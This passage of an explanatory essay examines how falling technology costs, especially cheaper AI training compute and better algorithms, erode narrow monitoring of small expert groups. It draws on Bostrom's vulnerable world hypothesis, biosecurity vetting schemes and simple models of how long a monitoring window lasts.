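# How the spread of technology erodes the monitoring of small expert groups

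## Watching the few people who could do the harm

Narrow monitoring means trying to prevent mass harm by vetting and watching only the people able to cause it, or the few suppliers they depend on, and leaving the general public alone. A government might check the records of scientists who work with anthrax, require a licence for some kinds of genetic engineering, or inspect the handful of companies that train the most powerful AI models. This approach depends on the group able to cause harm being small enough to watch, but technology tends to enlarge such groups as equipment gets cheaper and methods get easier. Biosecurity specialists and AI policy researchers therefore both face the question of how long narrow monitoring can work and what could replace it.

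Much of the vocabulary for discussing that problem comes from a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make.

### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either material is slow, costly and technically hard. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom imagines a world in which someone could make a bomb with just a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, arranged in the right way.

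Szilard then has no good option. If he keeps quiet, other physicists will stumble on the same idea, and if he explains to them why they should stop publishing, he spreads it himself. Bostrom supposes that Szilard is remarkably lucky, and that President Roosevelt believes the warning, closes the university physics departments and confines nuclear research to guarded government laboratories. The secret still gets out, because physicists who have lost their jobs try to guess the reason for the ban, disgruntled employees talk, and scientists abroad make the discovery on their own. Confiscating the ingredients also fails, because a state can outlaw glassmaking and seize batteries but cannot collect all the broken window glass.

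Bostrom generalises from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis. He proposes that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is the present state of affairs, in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the gravest crimes, no institution can reliably settle the hardest disputes between states, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

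The paper describes several ways a technology could bring this about, some involving arms races or pollution. Narrow monitoring is relevant to cases like easy nukes, where individuals or small groups gain the power to cause mass destruction.

### Two groups and their overlap

Hardly anyone would set off a home-made nuclear bomb, but Bostrom's argument depends only on the few who would, whether from ideological hatred, a wish for revenge, delusion or curiosity. He calls this group the apocalyptic residual. Its members would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it, so threats of punishment do not stop them.

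Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who studied whether terrorism could threaten humanity's survival, found several violent groups with an interest in doing so, but their ambition had "vastly outweighed their capability". So far, everyone else has been safe mostly because these groups lacked the means to do what they wanted.

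The danger comes from people who are in both the apocalyptic residual and the capable population, meaning everyone with the skill, tools and materials to carry out a given harmful act. (Bostrom calls the second group the "set of empowered actors".) If a fraction *p* of people belong to the residual and *N* people have the capability, about *p* × *N* people should be in both groups. Bostrom thinks it plausible that *p* is more than one in a million. If *p* is exactly one in a million and 10,000 people have the capability, the expected overlap is 0.01 of a person, or roughly a 1 per cent chance that the group contains anyone willing. When 10 million people have it, the expected overlap is ten people.

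Nobody has measured *p*, and the multiplication assumes that capable people are as likely as anyone else to want a massacre. They may be less likely, if years of training and steady employment filter out unstable people, or more likely, since a group bent on destruction can send its members to acquire the skill. The calculation is therefore useful for little beyond an order-of-magnitude estimate.

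How large an overlap the world can survive depends on how much harm each person in it could do. In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, anyone, however unskilled, can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. No single bomber could destroy civilisation, but it would clearly be in danger because hundreds of people, acting independently, would each destroy a city. In his "moderately easy nukes" scenario, five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. That would make an organisation like Aum Shinrikyo much more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that the scenario quite amounts to a threat to civilisation.

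He then replaces the bomb with a biological agent that also takes five people a year to make, but kills billions after release at a single point. In this scenario, "moderately easy bio-doom", he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because one success anywhere is enough. A technology can therefore bring down civilisation by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. The biological case is harder for narrow monitoring, because catching 99 teams out of 100 would save most of the cities in the nuclear scenario but would not prevent the catastrophe in the biological one.

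Bostrom expects little from trying to change people's motives, partly for a mathematical reason. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, or therefore how many willing users it would take to devastate civilisation. He spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so a weapon that lets an average individual kill a million people is about as likely as one that lets that individual kill ten million, and so on up to everyone alive, a range of about four tenfold steps. Halving the number of willing users has the same effect as halving the number each can kill, a shift of log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of one step. On this simple model, it averts disaster in about 0.3 ÷ 4 of the cases, or 7.5 per cent, which fits Bostrom's own estimate of a 5 or 10 per cent cut in risk.

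The same reasoning applies to the other factor in the multiplication, the number of people capable of doing the harm. Halving that number would also achieve little, but keeping it in the thousands when it could have reached billions would achieve a great deal. A technology that is hard to use keeps the number low even without policing.

### Vetting, licences and watched suppliers

Bostrom's practical suggestions for biology are mostly forms of narrow monitoring. He proposes background checks on staff in certain kinds of laboratory, supervision of their work, licences for amateur genetic engineering, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter rules on how biotech suppliers identify their customers, including buyers of synthetic DNA. DNA synthesis builds a strand with a chosen sequence from chemical ingredients, so a researcher can work from a sequence on a computer without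 a natural sample. Bostrom would leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

The United States has run a scheme of broadly this kind, the Federal Select Agent Program, since 2003. It regulates the possession, use and transfer of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. Laboratories must register, and they need permission before they send samples to one another. Anyone who wants access to the materials must pass a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 organisations and 8,902 approved people, or about one for every 38,000 US residents. That year its inspectors made 196 visits, and the programme barred 18 people from access and referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation. Its summary for the year lists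 no thefts and nine reported losses. Eight of these were record-keeping errors, and in the ninth case the laboratory recovered the missing material.

A state can evidently keep track of a group of this size. It is harder to tell whether the checks have prevented an attack. The most common reason for barring someone, in seven of the 18 cases, was unlawful presence in the United States, which has little to do with a wish to kill. A person with murderous intentions and a clean record would pass. Bostrom points to two further weaknesses. No worldwide system exists, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules. Such controls also focus on physical samples, while security specialists increasingly worry about information and technology. If attackers don't need access to the samples, a list of people who have access will miss some of those capable of an attack.

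The things to watch are different for AI. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model; Engine's *AI Essentials* includes processors, memory and storage in the term. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough compute can run it. Training a leading model takes more compute than most organisations can come close to affording, which keeps the number of developers small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using the amount of training compute to identify potentially high-risk models for closer scrutiny. Users can also be vetted. The Cairo Review's *AI Governance Glossary* describes "trusted-user regimes", under which only approved researchers, universities and corporate partners get full access to a highly capable model.

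An AI model can increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies put extra safeguards on models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

People who reject mass surveillance can accept most of these measures, because the burden falls only on a few thousand specialists who have chosen dangerous work and already expect locks, logs and inspections. For the worst case, Bostrom sketches an alternative in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He acknowledges that such powers could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. Some writers look for a middle course. In *Surveil things, not people*, the AI researcher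 Paul Christiano (2018) expected that one person's share of the world's resources might one day be enough to destroy it, and wanted society to monitor objects instead of people.

### A reprieve of several years

Bostrom expected narrow monitoring to weaken with time. He is generally pessimistic about changing people's motives, but he describes an exception. Some devastating technologies, he writes, might be difficult to use at first and might require special equipment. Several years could pass before an average person could master them. Until then, the only people able to use them might be bioscience experts who work in one particular type of laboratory. Closer screening of applicants for those jobs could then make "a meaningful dent in the risk" that a destructive person gets hold of the technology in its first few years.

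Screening may work here because, unlike the general population, the group is small and people must apply to join it. A laboratory director can interview forty applicants and turn one away. If the expected number of people both able and willing to do the harm is already well below one, rejecting a few doubtful candidates may bring it close to zero.

Bostrom calls this a "reprieve" rather than a solution. He values it because it allows time to introduce more lasting countermeasures before the technology becomes easy enough to spread to a wider population. On this view, even a short delay can be worth having. If a technology carries a substantial risk every month until defences are ready, delaying it by a month means one month less of that risk. Bostrom and van der Merwe gave the same advice to a general audience in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021). They wrote that governments might sensibly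 begin with limited measures, such as monitoring scientists and tracking dangerous materials, but that the protection would cover only some scenarios and "might be temporary".

Bostrom's claim is tentative. He uses "could" and "might" throughout the passage and gives no historical case or calculation for the figure of several years. He also doesn't think that every dangerous technology would allow a reprieve. One that needed only glass, metal and a battery would allow none, because everybody would already have the materials when the idea got out. Elsewhere in the paper he imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science* and a popular blogger explaining, about a week later, how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. The time left for a response might then be hours or days. Screening the laboratory's staff would not have helped in that case, because the result could be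 misused even if none of them meant any harm.

Readers have often taken Bostrom's paper to claim more than it does. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason for surveillance, which is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is, but he explicitly declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers. One early reader, in a discussion titled *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, took the universal monitoring scheme to be an extreme hypothetical and predicted that others would report it as a recommendation.

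The economist Robin Hanson raised a more substantial doubt in a reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that although Bostrom had not said the actual world was vulnerable, many people in the technology industry were saying something close to it, namely that guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking and the like were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. His objection does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns what some future invention might do. But anyone who claims that the number of people capable of a particular harm is already growing too fast for narrow monitoring does need such data.

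## The argument that narrow monitoring is temporary

The case against relying on narrow monitoring for long has five premises:

1. Some harms require only a fixed level of capability.
2. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling.
3. As the cost falls, the capable population grows.
4. In any large group, a small share of people would carry out the harm.
5. Monitoring that is reliable and tolerable for a small group is neither for a large one.

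If all five are true of some harm, narrow monitoring protects against it only until the capable population outgrows the monitoring. The monitoring window is the time from the capability's first appearance to that point.

Versions of this argument are common in AI policy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes better algorithms as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute, because they reduce the compute needed for any given capability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) concluded that overseeing the companies that spend most on training would help with the most severe risks "at least for a time". Meanwhile, cheaper training would let more and more people reproduce the same capabilities.

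The argument has to be judged separately for each harm. It may hold for copying a known virus but not for building a nuclear bomb, because the key material has remained expensive.

### Why it does not follow that everyone must be watched

Concluding that the state must watch the whole population when narrow monitoring fails requires a sixth premise, that no chokepoint or defence would be enough.

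A chokepoint is a scarce input, held by few suppliers, that everyone pursuing a capability must obtain. If a million people know how to build a dangerous virus but must all buy DNA from one of twenty companies, the government can monitor those companies. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls of this kind on laboratory equipment and DNA orders, which could stop an attacker even after AI models have made the necessary knowledge widely available.

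A defence makes attempts to cause harm fail or do little damage, though people can still make them. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage to an acceptable level. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) favours adaptation partly because restrictions on AI models tend to block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder terrorists, but also students and scientists trying to fight disease.

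The sixth premise is sometimes true. In Bostrom's easy nukes example, there is no scarce input to control, and he doubts that any technology could protect a city from a nuclear explosion. But he designed the example to have these features, and a real technology may lack them. Even if all six premises hold, they show only that universal monitoring is the one remaining way to prevent the harm once the technology exists, not that people should accept it.

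The AI policy researcher Helen Toner objects to a similar leap in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, that this could make hugely destructive attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only way to manage the risk is a strict regime to prevent widespread access to the models. She would rather use the delay before a capability spreads to build defences, because she expects a strict regime to damage freedom and to fail anyway.

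### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

Toner expects failure because of a difference between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers only the most capable systems at any given time, while a fixed-capability target covers any system that reaches a set level of ability, however old or cheap it is.

A government that wants to know how fast the leading AI companies are advancing has a frontier target. It can watch the largest computing clusters, because training the best models takes enormous compute. If the government wants to stop a novice from engineering smallpox in a garage, it has a fixed-capability target and has to worry about every model that can give the necessary help, including models that were impressive years ago and now run on ordinary equipment. Toner writes that a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip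 a couple of years later.

She imagines a world in which nuclear technology keeps improving, so that a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, with less and less enrichment. At first, governments can track large stocks of uranium and the few advanced enrichment plants. As the required amount shrinks, they have to track smaller stocks and more people. Eventually governments have to scrutinize anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls become "more and more invasive" and less effective.

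Toner's example fits the argument better than the easy nukes example because narrow monitoring works well in it for a while and then becomes less effective. Easy nukes leave no time for narrow monitoring.

Rules based on training compute could become less effective in the same way. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international agreement banning training runs above a compute limit. As algorithms improve, developers could train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows, so governments would have to lower the limit and find and inspect smaller clusters. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

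It is not obvious which harms need only a fixed level of capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical way to think about this by comparing two developers. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only one also keeps increasing its spending exponentially. If performance has a ceiling, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero, because the richer developer runs out of room to improve while the poorer one keeps improving. If performance has no ceiling, the gap normally persists, except when performance grows even more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

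Once a model can guide someone through making a working copy of a known virus, a better model seems to add little, so the poorer developer's model will eventually be good enough. Breaking into a computer network is different if the owners keep strengthening it with the newest models, because an attack that worked last year may fail this year. Toner has heard people generalise from such cases and argue that the most advanced models can always defend against older ones. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of a broader defensive effort.

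The choice of measure can also change the answer. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, whereas the number of nines in a system's reliability (99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on) can increase without limit. An airline might care about every extra nine, but an attacker who can retry after failing may be satisfied with a moderate success rate, and for that attacker the cheaper model catches up.

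### More capable people, and a few willing ones

A fall in cost increases the number of capable people only if cost was what kept others out. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to start new pandemics single-handedly.

Montague (2023), by contrast, argues that only a constrained kind of research and development programme could produce a biological agent capable of very severe harm, and that such a programme leaves a large footprint. Montague therefore recommends that intelligence agencies look for the footprint and that governments avoid damaging restrictions on large numbers of biologists. If this is right, cheaper tools may greatly increase the number of people who can do genetic engineering without increasing the number who can cause a catastrophe nearly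 as much. Esvelt's forecast does not settle the matter, because it mainly concerns access to information, and people also need skill and materials to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom relies on the law of large numbers for the claim that some capable people would be willing to carry out such an attack, but the share who are willing could change. He thinks the idea would be especially likely to attract people after one attack had made it familiar. Esvelt argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people who want to destroy all human life are more common than listeners might think.

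### How long the window might last

A simple model combines falling cost, a growing capable population and a small willing share. Let *N*(*t*) be the capable population after *t* years:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *g*^(*at*)

Here *N*₀ is the capable population at the start, and *g* is the factor by which the price falls each year. The exponent *a* describes how quickly the number of people who can afford the price grows as it falls. If *a* is 1, halving the price doubles that number. If *a* is 0.5, the price must fall to a quarter to double it.

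Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have the capability at first, the cost falls fourfold each year, *a* is 1, and one person in a million is willing to do the harm.

| Years since the capability appeared | Capable population | Expected number both willing and capable | Chance of at least one such person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16,000 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
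| 3 | 64,000 | 0.064 | 6% |
| 4 | 256,000 | 0.26 | 23% |
| 5 | 1,024,000 | 1.02 | 64% |

Now suppose that the authorities can monitor 50,000 people. The window closes when the capable population reaches that number. If *M* is the monitoring capacity, the length of the window is

*T* = ln(*M* ÷ *N*₀) ÷ (*a* × ln *g*)

With these inputs, *T* is ln 50 ÷ ln 4, or about 2.8 years. Expanding the authorities' capacity a hundredfold, to five million people, adds only another 3.3 years. Halving the exponential growth rate, for example by reducing *a* from 1 to 0.5, doubles the original window to 5.6 years, which adds nearly as much time as the hundredfold expansion.

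The window for narrow monitoring starts when a dangerous capability appears, even if nobody has noticed it yet. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss some dangerous capabilities until a model is already widely available. If the authorities take a year to recognise the danger, they lose more than a third of a 2.8-year window.

The growth rate is also the hardest input to estimate. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. With the other inputs unchanged, setting *g* to 3 gives a window of 3.6 years, and setting it to 60 gives just under one year. Neither figure is a forecast, because compute is only part of the cost of causing most harms and nobody has measured *a*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which examines how states could enforce international AI agreements, likewise concludes that how long current enforcement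 measures remain viable depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve.

Monitoring may get cheaper too. Bostrom expects falling prices for cameras, data storage and automated analysis to make mass surveillance affordable. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, continuous monitoring of everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. If monitoring capacity doubles every year while the capable population quadruples, the window in the example lasts 5.6 years. If capacity also quadruples every year, the window never closes. The claim that monitoring becomes unreliable as the group grows therefore holds only if monitoring improves more slowly than the dangerous capability spreads. Even if monitoring were very cheap, the people under it could find it intolerable.

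Disaster may not follow immediately when the window ends. When the capable population reaches 50,000, the expected number of willing people in it is only 0.05, and that number takes another 2.2 years to reach one. But if one attacker could kill billions, a 5 per cent chance that someone is both capable and willing is already very serious.

The table treats willingness as a fixed trait, but people can become willing over time. The physician John Sotos modelled this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). In his model, each of *E* actors has the means to end technical civilisation and a probability *P* of using them in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*).

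*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this formula to about 180,000 people who each wrote at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had the necessary means and a one-in-a-million chance per year of using them, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 such people, it would be 251 years. The 180,000 figure is a very loose upper guide to the number of dangerous people, and Sotos says that far fewer are engineering organisms.

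Sotos also derives a correction for a growing group. If *T* is the median survival time for a group of constant size and *r* is the continuous growth rate, the median for the growing group is ln(1 + *rT*) ÷ *r*. With the same one-in-a-million yearly chance, a constant group of 1,000 gives a median of 693 years. If the group starts at 1,000 and quadruples every year, the median is about five years, so an assessment that counts only the people capable today can be far too reassuring.

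### What would break the model

Exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. In the example, the capable population would exceed the world's population in less than 12 years. Sotos calls his growth model nonsensical over even moderately long periods and uses it only for short ones. It matters more whether growth stops before the group becomes too large to monitor.

The capable population would stop growing early if the cost had a floor. Suppose the cost falls fourfold in each of the first two years and then stops falling. The population levels off at 16,000, well below the 50,000 people the authorities can monitor, so narrow monitoring can continue indefinitely.

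An input that does not get cheaper has a similar effect. If AI advice makes up half the initial cost of an attack and laboratory work the other half, making the advice free only halves the total cost. With *a* equal to 1, the capable population doubles to 2,000 and grows no further. A forecast based on AI prices alone could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

Better defences can raise the capability an attacker needs. In Sotos's model this reduces *E*, because someone whose attack would fail no longer has the means to end civilisation. But a single improvement only delays the growth. If a new vaccine makes a successful attack ten times as expensive, the capable population falls to a tenth, and at fourfold yearly growth it recovers in about 1.7 years. To hold the number steady, defenders would have to raise the attacker's costs fourfold every year.

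The model also treats early experts and later arrivals as equally likely to be willing to cause the harm. Sotos notes that an extended model could give each subgroup its own probability. If experts are less likely to be willing, the early years are safer than they appear in the table, and the danger rises more steeply as other people gain the capability. But in Sotos's model, a single person who trains as an expert in order to cause the harm and is certain to act reduces the survival time to zero. Monitors would then have to find that person even if the capable population were tiny.

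### Gradual and sudden spread

So far the capable population has grown smoothly, which gives the authorities some warning. They can see it pass 4,000 and then 16,000, and prepare for 64,000. But a capability can also spread in one step. A company may publish a model's weights, or a thief may post them online. A scientific paper may turn out to contain a recipe that anyone can follow. Toner also mentions that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

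*Is the cat out of the bag?*, a post about who knows how to build advanced AI, gives what it calls a very rough ranking of the causes that speed up its spread. The theft, leak or deliberate release of trained models and training algorithms ranks above cheaper compute. Pilz and colleagues write that publishing a model's parameters leads to immediate and irreversible diffusion.

The growth formula can't be used to estimate the window in such cases. If the number of capable people jumps overnight from 1,000 to a million, authorities will be overwhelmed whether they can monitor 5,000 people or 50,000. The window lasts until the release, so its length depends on the decisions and security of whoever holds the model or the recipe.

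The gradual spread of a technology can make a sudden release more likely. Suppose five companies can train a dangerous model, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of publishing it or losing it to thieves. The chance of at least one release in a year is about 5 per cent. If cheaper training raises the number of companies to fifty, the chance rises to about 39 per cent. Supervising developers is therefore most likely to prevent a sudden release while training is still expensive.

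## How cheaper computing and better algorithms widen access to AI capabilities

The argument that narrow monitoring is temporary depends on the cost of a dangerous capability continuing to fall. In AI, the cost of training a model has fallen for two reasons. Chip makers offer more computing power per dollar, and researchers find algorithms that achieve more with the same computing power. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in one equation:

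*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations, the calculations a chip performs, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, *p*. Performance is something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing working code. Capabilities may appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly.

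### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose better chips and algorithms together make each training dollar ten times as productive. A model that used to cost $100 million now costs $10 million. This fall over time in the cost of reaching a given level of performance is the access effect. A developer who still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion. This rise over time in the performance a given budget buys is the performance effect.

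Both effects follow from the equation. Let *f*꜀ be the two functions combined, so that *p* = *f*꜀(*i*), and suppose a fixed level of performance costs *i*\* today. When *f*꜀ improves, *i*\* buys more than that level, which is the performance effect. Since performance rises with spending, a budget smaller than *i*\* now reaches the old level, which is the access effect. In the simplest case, the improvement gives every developer the same multiplier *E*, regardless of budget, and the cost of the old level falls to *i*\* ÷ *E*.

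Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors: a large investor trying to build the best models in the world, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small academic group. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual or small group. By then, the large investor's newest models are far better and may have another dangerous capability that nobody else can yet reproduce.

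Dangerous capabilities that need high performance should therefore appear first at the companies that spend most on training, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and an inspector who looked only at the most expensive training runs would miss them.

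The leading companies have also used cheaper training to build better models instead of cutting their budgets. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, making this point. Amodei says leading companies regularly find ways to save compute, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, though training accounts for only part of that.

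### How fast the cost is falling

Pilz and colleagues give two examples of the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell nearly fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic reported that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year.

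Hardware accounts for the smaller part of the trend. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years, or rose about 1.4-fold a year. Extending that rate to the present is an assumption. The total supply of chips is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, but that figure measures how much computing power companies buy and doesn't directly measure its price.

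Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, close to the rate researchers found for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which places results from many tests on a single scale, estimates the gain at about sixfold a year.

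The table shows how the price of a training run that costs $100 million today would fall at these rates if hardware price-performance keeps doubling every two years.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (doubling every 16 months) | $42 million | $17.7 million | $7.4 million |
| 2-fold | $35 million | $12.5 million | $4.4 million |
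| 2.8-fold (doubling every eight months) | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 6-fold | $11.8 million | $1.4 million | $160,000 |

In the last row, the cost falls by a factor of 6 × √2, or about 8.5, each year, and by a factor of 611 over three years. With an eight-month doubling, the cost falls fourfold each year, the same rate as in the earlier example of the monitoring window.

The same arithmetic shows how long smaller developers would have to wait. If the cost falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer with budget *b* can reproduce a model that cost *B* after

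*D* = ln(*B* ÷ *b*) ÷ ln *g* years

With a sixfold algorithmic gain, a company with $1 million could reproduce the $100 million model after 2.2 years, and an individual with $10,000 after 4.3 years. With a twofold gain, the waits would be 4.4 and 8.9 years.

When the leading companies raise their budgets, new capabilities appear sooner, but individuals can't afford them any sooner. At the faster rate, a company that spends ten times as much reaches a new capability about a year earlier, which would give the authorities an extra year between its first appearance and its arrival in a small workshop.

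### Staff, data and failed runs

These prices cover only the computing time for one successful run. The developer also has to pay for staff, data, preliminary experiments and failed runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, needed 2.788 million hours of chip time for its final training run. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, not counting anything DeepSeek tried beforehand.

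Some of these costs may hardly fall. If a team needs $5 million for salaries and experiments whatever the price of compute, the $100 million run in the last row still costs about $5.2 million after three years. Most individuals couldn't afford that, though many companies could. Money alone may not be enough, because training across thousands of chips is difficult and few people have done it.

A developer copying an old result avoids some of the original expense. It knows the result is possible and can skip any failures the first developer described. It should also need no more data than the first developer used, although some of that data may be private. Someone who can download a finished model's published weights avoids nearly all the training cost.

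Secrecy makes advances harder to copy. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that such advances now spread mainly when employees change companies, when someone leaks them, or when other researchers discover them independently. A small developer that is always one year behind on algorithms pays six times as much in the last row, or about $980,000 after three years instead of $160,000. Its price still falls at the same rate, but a year later.

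### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table assumes that better algorithms help small developers as much as large ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) questions this. It separates compute-independent advances, which help at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which do little or even worsen performance until a developer has a lot of compute. It measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs.

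Their main example of a compute-dependent advance is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It processes all the words in a passage at once, while earlier designs processed them one at a time. In 2017 tests of English-to-German translation, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and a basic transformer did better with about 23 times fewer (3.3 × 10¹⁸). In English-to-French translation, a larger transformer matched a system that had used over 50 times as much compute. In very small models, however, older designs can be more efficient because the transformer's overheads outweigh its advantages.

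Mixture-of-experts models, a later example, save compute by using only a few of their many sub-networks for each word. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the gain at about sevenfold and think most of it comes in very large models, such as those trained with more than 10²³ operations.

The team also trained small language models of two sizes with some of these techniques. Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent techniques made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. That fits the theory, but the experiments stopped well short of the scale at which the large gains should appear, and the team took its figures for those gains from earlier papers. Josephson, a co-author, puts the test model at about 165 million parameters.

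Nobody has established how much of the progress depends on scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain, while the paper itself attributes "a large portion" of progress to advances that work at any scale. If Josephson is right, small developers have benefited much less than the usual estimates imply.

Scale dependence can also distort the estimates. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match it, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. But the company has also tripled its compute since 2025, and some of the new methods work better at the larger scale. If it tested the new methods with the 10²⁵ operations it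 used in 2025, the older algorithms might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small for a company that measures its progress every few months, because its compute grows little between measurements. A small developer's position is different because, after three years of sixfold yearly gains, it would use only about 4.6 × 10²³ operations to match a run of 10²⁶. If the new methods work less well at that size, it needs a larger run and more money. With a twofold yearly gain instead of a sixfold one, the run would cost $4.4 million after three years.

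Still, a method that needs a certain number of operations becomes affordable as operations get cheaper. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the 2017 training run of the basic transformer would cost about $5, and a run of 10²³ operations would cost about $140,000. A university department can now use gains that were once limited to the richest laboratories. Because gains can depend on scale, access widens more slowly and less evenly, but it would stop widening only if all future gains needed more compute than small developers could ever buy.

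### Whether cheap models catch up with the best

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that models trained on small budgets will eventually come close to the best (summarised in a research brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026). It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms.

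The result depends on how quickly extra compute stops helping. Researchers measure a language model's errors in predicting text by its loss, where lower is better. In a simplified form of the relationship, loss is *L*₀ + *k* × *C*^(−α). *C* is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional operations, and *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The difference between the two developers is then

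*k* × (*C*ₛ^(−α) − *C*ₗ^(−α))

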